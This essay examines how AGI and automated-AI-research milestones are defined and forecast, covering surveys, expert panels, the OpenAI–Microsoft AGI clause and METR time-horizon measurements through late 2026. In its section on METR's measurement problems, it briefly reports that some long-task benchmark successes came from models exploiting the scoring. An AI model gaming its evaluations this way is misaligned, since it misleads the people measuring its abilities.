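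The Angry Birds forecast may not have been wrong, because respondents were predicting what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, and no leading laboratory seems to have tried seriously. Both tallies counted what AI had publicly done, which is easier to check but can make a correct forecast of feasibility look wrong.

The scorers also disagreed about milestones that AI had reached by a different method from the one specified. One milestone was a program that could write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, when given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex could write the code, but it had been trained on public software that included many copies of quicksort. A researcher at AI Impacts argued that it had therefore been given far more than the wording allowed. The February scorer replied that "given"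 referred to what the system sees when it does the task, and that the wording would otherwise have said "trained only on".

An item on sorting very long lists caused a similar dispute because its wording called for a particular kind of neural network. The scorer counted it as achieved based on a learned sorting method that wasn't a language model, and the AI Impacts researcher eventually deferred to him. The forecasts implied that AI would reach about nine milestones. It reached ten if these two items count, which is slightly faster than expected, and eight if they don't, which is slightly slower.

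Whether AI had reached the milestone for StarCraft II, a strategy game, depended on the milestone's exact wording. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of human players in 2019, but the milestone required AI to beat the best players using only a video of the screen. AlphaStar hadn't beaten the very best players under fair conditions, and it received information about the game in another form. The February scorer first counted the milestone as reached, then changed his mind.

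The 2022 survey makes the 2016 result look more like luck. AI Impacts asked mostly new respondents about the same 32 milestones, with the same wording. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than these researchers expected, and none on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance each of happening by then.

AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players, which the judges accepted as good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but in 2022 the median respondent expected AI to reach this milestone in 2027. Perhaps respondents saw a milestone that AI had already reached and assumed they had misunderstood the question. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that, according to the judges, were reached by ChatGPT, which came out three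 months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. He calls the extreme version Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If people said "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 and the event happened in 2023, the 2016 group would look much more accurate than the 2022 group, though neither knew anything. The real answers fell about halfway between a constant number of years and a fixed date. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later.

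Not every milestone followed this pattern. In 2016 the researchers didn't expect AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, until 2051. By 2022 they had moved their estimate to 2027. The 2025 Olympiad gold-medal scores came from a different contest, but they suggest the revision was right.

The HLMI date didn't follow the pattern either. If researchers had kept HLMI 45 years away, as it was in 2016, the date would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2069 in the latest one. The date in the latest survey was actually 2042.

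## Milestones decided by people's judgement

AI Impacts doesn't have to decide whether HLMI has arrived, because nobody resolves its questions or scores its respondents. If forecasts will be scored, the question needs a way to settle the answer. Question writers who doubt that any list of tests captures AGI sometimes name a judge instead, and forecasters predict the judge's verdict.

### Convincing Nick Bostrom

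In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. One question had the title "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI". Bostrom, who ran one of the earlier surveys with Müller, is a philosopher best known for his book *Superintelligence*. Forecasters gave the chance that he would affirm AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the question does turn on his word and not on a test. The table gives each group's median forecast, from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

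| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Fewer than 50 of the 169 entrants answered, and only five of them were AI experts, so one expert changing their mind could move that group's median a long way. Discussion cut the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts by 42 percent, but the spread among the AI experts tripled.

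Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100. The superforecasters' estimate rises by 54 percentage points between those years, so they can't have treated his lifespan as a limit. They seem to have been forecasting whether AI would have convinced someone with his views by each date.

In its written argument, one team listed the difficulty of both building AGI and convincing Bostrom. Another borrowed Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and suggested that whoever runs it might want to stop us from building AGI. At the other extreme, a team that forecast a 55 percent chance by 2030 and 100 percent by 2050 thought the most likely obstacle was a catastrophe unrelated to AI.

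The tournament also had a test-based question, which required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. A straight line between the table's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 reaches a 50 percent chance of Bostrom's affirmation around 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. By these estimates, both groups expected AI to pass the tests at least ten years before Bostrom's affirmation.

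A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, much lower than the roughly 42 percent that the same straight line gives for Bostrom's affirmation by then. Perhaps forecasters expected him to be convinced long before machines could cheaply replace all human labour. His survey with Müller had used a fairly low standard, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

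But the comparison is rough, because more than twice as many superforecasters answered the later survey, it offered no reward for accuracy, and their answers were hard to reconcile. About 26 percent of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

Accuracy was hard to reward in the tournament too, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay the forecaster. The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting how other skilled forecasters will answer. These scores are available quickly, but they measure agreement with other forecasters, who could all be wrong about Bostrom or about AI.

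### A vote by the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. The panel was meant to avoid vague claims about AGI by asking specific, testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). But in its eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI and made the panel the judge of the answer.

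Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they would expect this to happen if it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI in this question means a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025.
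- Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running it, is no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes the first criterion demanding, since a system that outperformed top lawyers on 95 percent of their tasks but top accountants on only 85 percent of theirs would fail. The second criterion is generous because it allows a system to cost up to $500 for work that a professional would do for $100, so a system could count as AGI and still be too expensive to be worth using. HLMI, by contrast, has to be cheaper than people and also covers physical work.

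Fixing the human baseline at 2025 prevents it from rising as professionals get better AI tools. However, a panel voting in 2050 can't test a system against the professionals of 2025, so it will have to rely on old records and memory.

A footnote in the same announcement instead describes the milestone as the first year a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but a system might outperform people on "the vast majority" of all tasks and still fail in a few whole occupations. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit and the vote. The detailed criteria are the better guide to the forecasts because the institute presents them as the definition panelists used.

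### Why the median date isn't 2050

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave a 25 percent chance that this will happen by 2039, 50 percent by 2050, and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. To include it, we multiply the two answers:

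$$P(\text{by } 2050) = P(\text{before } 2100) \times P(\text{by } 2050 \mid \text{before } 2100) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the unconditional chance is about 40 percent by 2047.

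These figures are only approximate because each is the product of two medians, and the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Second panelist | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third panelist | 95% | 70% | 67% |
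| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 percent, but the median panelist's overall chance is 25 percent. If the first two panelists swapped their answers in the middle column, the median overall chance would be 40 percent. Multiplying medians generally works when the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible for real panelists, so 40 percent is probably close. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

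Another survey question suggests that experts don't think AI needs to meet this definition to change the world. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture, well above the 20 percent for AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so the two can't be compared precisely.

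### Forecasting a panel or forecasting AI

The 80 percent is a forecast of a vote, so it combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the voters. Two forecasters could both answer about 80 percent while disagreeing about AI. One might think AGI is 95 percent likely this century but expect the panel to withhold agreement in one of every six cases where it arrives. The other might think AGI is 70 percent likely but expect the panel to agree because of hype in a third of the cases where it doesn't arrive.

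The writer titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question for mixing these beliefs. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI matched each of several scenarios, and reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The average expert thought 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid-progress scenario. Someone who considered rapid progress almost impossible could still have given that answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to wrongly judge that it had happened. The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended asking questions that it can score, and said the problem didn't affect its main findings.

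The AGI question is better in this respect because panelists answer it with a probability. But the result still depends on who counts as a panelist. In LEAP's first surveys, the experts included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. If "LEAP panelists" includes the public, their answers alone could decide the vote. The public also expects slower progress than the experts do. In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2037, seven years later than the experts' date.

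Even if all the judges were experts, it would still be unclear which experts are best placed to judge. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and concludes that each group has different weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seem especially reliable.

We can already partly check one of the panel's shorter-range forecasts. When the eighth survey began, the longest software task that any model could complete with 80 percent success would take a skilled person about 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR listed a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was 84 percent of the expected increase.

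The experts were probably too cautious about this benchmark, which is a weak reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than their median forecast of 2050. It is weak because benchmark scores have often improved much faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs, so the experts could be wrong about the benchmark and still be right about how soon AI will be useful in those jobs.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

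LEAP panelists gain little from their verdict on AGI, but for several years a similar verdict could have been worth billions of dollars under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so someone has to judge what counts as "most" and "outperform". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the definition more concrete. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement between them counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors,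 about $100 billion.

A profit test is easier to apply than the charter, but it measures profit rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with no competitors, while a system as capable as any professional might earn very little if rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. The word "able" also makes the test depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide what a system could earn before it has earned it.

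TechRadar describes the original clause as vague and says that only OpenAI could invoke it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI.

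OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An independent panel was a sensible remedy, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members, explain how the companies would choose them, or define AGI.

The panel apparently never had to rule. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announced terms don't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. This is an inference from a public summary, but a reasonable one, since the payments no longer depend on technical progress and both the payments and the licence now have fixed end dates.

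OpenAI said one benefit of the change was greater predictability. The companies may have had other reasons too, but their decision is informative because they could afford any lawyers and experts they wanted and still chose fixed dates over a judgement about whether AGI had been reached.

### "AGI has arrived"

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a claim of AGI no longer seemed to have any effect on the Microsoft contract. Brockman had said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he was less definite about when. Live Science reports that he suggested people might look back and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He later wrote that the industry was moving into the AGI era, whether one viewed it as "this model, the last one, or the next one". A forecasting platform couldn't resolve a question from that statement, because the three models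 have different release dates and the next one didn't exist yet.

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, writing that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies.

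Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus preferred a list of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and estimated that Astra met one or two of them. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) notes that this list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. Marcus isn't a neutral judge either, because he has a reputation as a prominent AI critic to protect.

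ARC Prize had some of the best evidence that Astra was AGI, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Astra had beaten the human baseline on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on its launch page as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public playing puzzle games, so beating it is weak evidence about whether Astra could learn a job such as accounting.

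The public debate relied on a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had used a harness (the software around the model) with OpenAI's own features, while Sol had used the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so the harness accounted for much of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

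TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page after publishing it, and not all the changes favoured Astra. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. A judge of AGI would have had to assess all this within days of the launch, using figures that came largely from the company making the claim.

### Judges compared with tests

If a question written in March 2026 had defined AGI as a score of 95 percent on ARC-AGI-3, six months later it would have resolved Yes under one harness and stayed open under the other. A Yes would have committed the platform to the claim that AGI had been achieved, which the benchmark's designers rejected. A judge can look at both scores and ask whether the system has the ability the designers were trying to detect. A judge can also keep using new evidence after a benchmark saturates.

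For some milestones, a question writer may have little choice but to rely on people's judgement, such as a jury's decision on whether an uploaded mind is a faithful copy of a person.

The disadvantage is that people's standards change. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes how the meaning of AGI has shifted since it was a term in technical papers. Standards could rise as people get used to capable machines and notice mainly what they still can't do. They could also fall if companies announce AGI so often that the term comes to mean less. LEAP's written definition should limit both effects if panelists consult it when they vote rather than rely on their general impression of the term.

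Critics often accuse people who reject a claim of AGI of moving the goalposts. ARC Prize has a good defence because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. It had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and it admitted after Astra's results that this was wrong. A panel could protect itself in the same way by publishing, before anyone claims that a system qualifies, what evidence it would and wouldn't accept.

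A majority vote reduces the influence of any one person's views or financial interests, which is its main advantage over a single judge like Bostrom. But if opinion shifts slowly, the date when a majority agrees depends heavily on who votes. Suppose support for the claim that AGI exists grows by two percentage points a year. Replacing a few sceptics with enthusiasts could raise support by six points and bring the milestone forward by three years without any change in AI.

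Titotal proposes fixing this by asking panelists directly how likely a given level of AI progress is, plus separate questions that the institute can score. If LEAP did this for AGI, anyone could compare the panelists' forecast of AI progress with their forecast of the vote and see how much their doubts about the panel affect the forecast date.

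## Automated coders and the length of tasks AI can finish

Many forecasters now ask only about AI's ability to do the job of building better AI, whereas a panel ruling on AGI has to weigh its performance in every occupation. If AI could do that job, each generation might design the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the dates of most other milestones would depend on when this began. thezvi expects that AI able to take over AI research would quickly lead to AI able to do any digital work. Research at an AI company is also easier to track than "human-level" ability in general, because it leaves code and experiment logs, and a computer can often check whether the code works.

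### Coder, researcher, expert

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's first milestone is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where a company building AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering.

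*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later stages. A company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather "fire all their human researchers and rely solely on automated AI researchers" than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". The update also describes TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so the definition apparently excludes physical work.

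The definitions of the coder and the researcher depend on a choice that companies are unlikely to face, because a company can keep both its staff and its AI. A company could have an automated coder without laying anyone off, since people working with AI may still do better than AI alone. Layoffs would also be weak evidence of one, because companies cut staff to save money too.

Asking employees what they would give up to keep AI comes closer to testing the AI Futures definitions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. An answer of 100 percent of headcount would roughly match the definitions. However, the choice was hypothetical, and a team might tolerate a loss for three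 months that it couldn't tolerate permanently.

Evaluators can also inspect a company's internal evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators saw a private version of the company's report and a large amount of internal data. They thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If evaluators with this much access can say only that a crossing is plausible, outsiders are unlikely to be able to date an automated coder to within a few months. A forecasting question about one would probably have to rely on a statement from the company or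 an inspector.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most published dates for the automated coder have started from METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $k$ controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent.

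Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's summary that the best public models in February and March 2026 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours. The first horizon is eight times the second, so $k = 2/3$. On that curve, a model has about a 31 percent chance of finishing a 40-hour task, and reaches 90 percent only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. If the curve still held at 99 percent, a company that needed that reliability could trust the model only with tasks that take a person under a minute.

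METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for how long an AI can work unattended. In May 2026, METR listed an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The model's 50 percent horizon was 16 hours or more, but METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was using.

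METR has since added harder tasks, which take people far longer than those in its original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them to update the measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from another news outlet, so they are best treated as approximate.

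### Counting doublings to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes $\log_2(2000/16) \approx 7.0$ doublings, so the projected date for AI to finish "a year of work" depends on how long each doubling takes. The table counts from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time per doubling | Horizon reaches a work year |
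|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 89 days | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 196 days | About the end of 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | 9.3 | 4 months | About April 2029 |

METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates put the doubling time close to four months. The date moves by two years depending on whether the faster or slower trend is used, and by about nine months if the required reliability is 80 percent instead of 50. METR's newest figures barely change the middle of this range. If the horizon is a 40-hour week in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work year in about May 2028.

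These dates assume that every doubling takes equally long, and small departures from that assumption change them a great deal. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, seven doublings finish in December 2027 and the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. If each later one takes 10 percent longer instead, seven doublings finish in May 2029.

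This assumption can outweigh everything else in the AI Futures Project's own model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter that governs it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and gives a later date, around 2032, for the 99% automation in the title.

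The AI Futures model also has to set the time horizon at which AI would count as an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had set it at three years of work with 80 percent reliability, but in April 2026 he lowered it to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the new definition alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group also cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Together with other revisions, these changes moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A simple extrapolation to the same one-year horizon gives April 2029. His mid-2028 median is earlier probably because he expects doubling times to shorten.

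By August the group had lost some confidence in the whole approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. An AI could complete isolated year-long tasks and still be unable to maintain a company's code.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If engineers were 1.5 times as fast with AI and uplift minus 1 doubled every six months, they would be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. Uplift is closer to the milestone itself, but extrapolating it requires knowing its current value, which is very hard to measure.

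### The November 2026 revisions

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

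The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as being confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

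Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They calculated that this speed-up put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

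This was a sharp reversal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. A passage quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts put uplift, the measure closest to research speed, at only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then.

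On November 10, Eli Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change, but compared several ways of estimating the date. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

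| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

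The straight-line method tracks "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Several of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them use data from Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures its models or its staff's productivity would shift several of the dates in the same direction. The earliest date also assumes that the 1.7 figure is right. The dates moved later when the group added a requirement that the model's runs show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

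The 1.7 figure is not robust. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Applying the same 80 percent share to 1.4 leaves an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3, which would have surprised forecasters much less. METR said the all-developer figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

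thezvi thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a way to score the result, but much real work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with records of how AI performs inside companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from capability scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI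 figure.

Part of this gap exists because METR bases its human times on generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that someone who already knows the particular field or code might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours could take one hour for the engineer who would normally do it.

A constant gap would delay the automated coder without preventing it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* instead estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as those on METR's suite, and reports no sign that the difference is growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy to check, it estimates horizons about 20 times longer than METR's.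 A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of 320 hours on easily checked programming and six hours on randomly chosen company tasks.

OpenAI's published figures suggest how both sides could be partly right. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair of figures gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On this reading, agents have become much more likely to manage long tasks but are still unreliable on short ones. This calculation is rough because each curve rests on just two points and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. It suggests that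 an automated coder, which has to work without engineers to catch its mistakes, could be much further away than the 50 percent trend implies.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. The success rates would understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which requests the agents handle well.

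METR's measurements have problems even for the tasks they cover. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Its 12-hour figure for early 2026 had an interval of 5 to 61 hours, more than three and a half doublings wide. A review found that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited the scoring.

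The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR introduced a new task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days. Over seven doublings, the shorter doubling time alone makes the forecast date more than four months earlier.

### How much faster is the research?

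Developers publish several measures of how far AI has automated their own work. Anthropic says Claude led under 1 percent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code isn't necessarily better code, and faster coding may just leave researchers waiting for experiments to finish.

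Anthropic employees gave still higher estimates in informal polls, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and pointed to research showing that people answer such questions poorly.

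The more careful estimate of twofold progress also has caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and smaller experiments. OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the wider frontier since late 2024.

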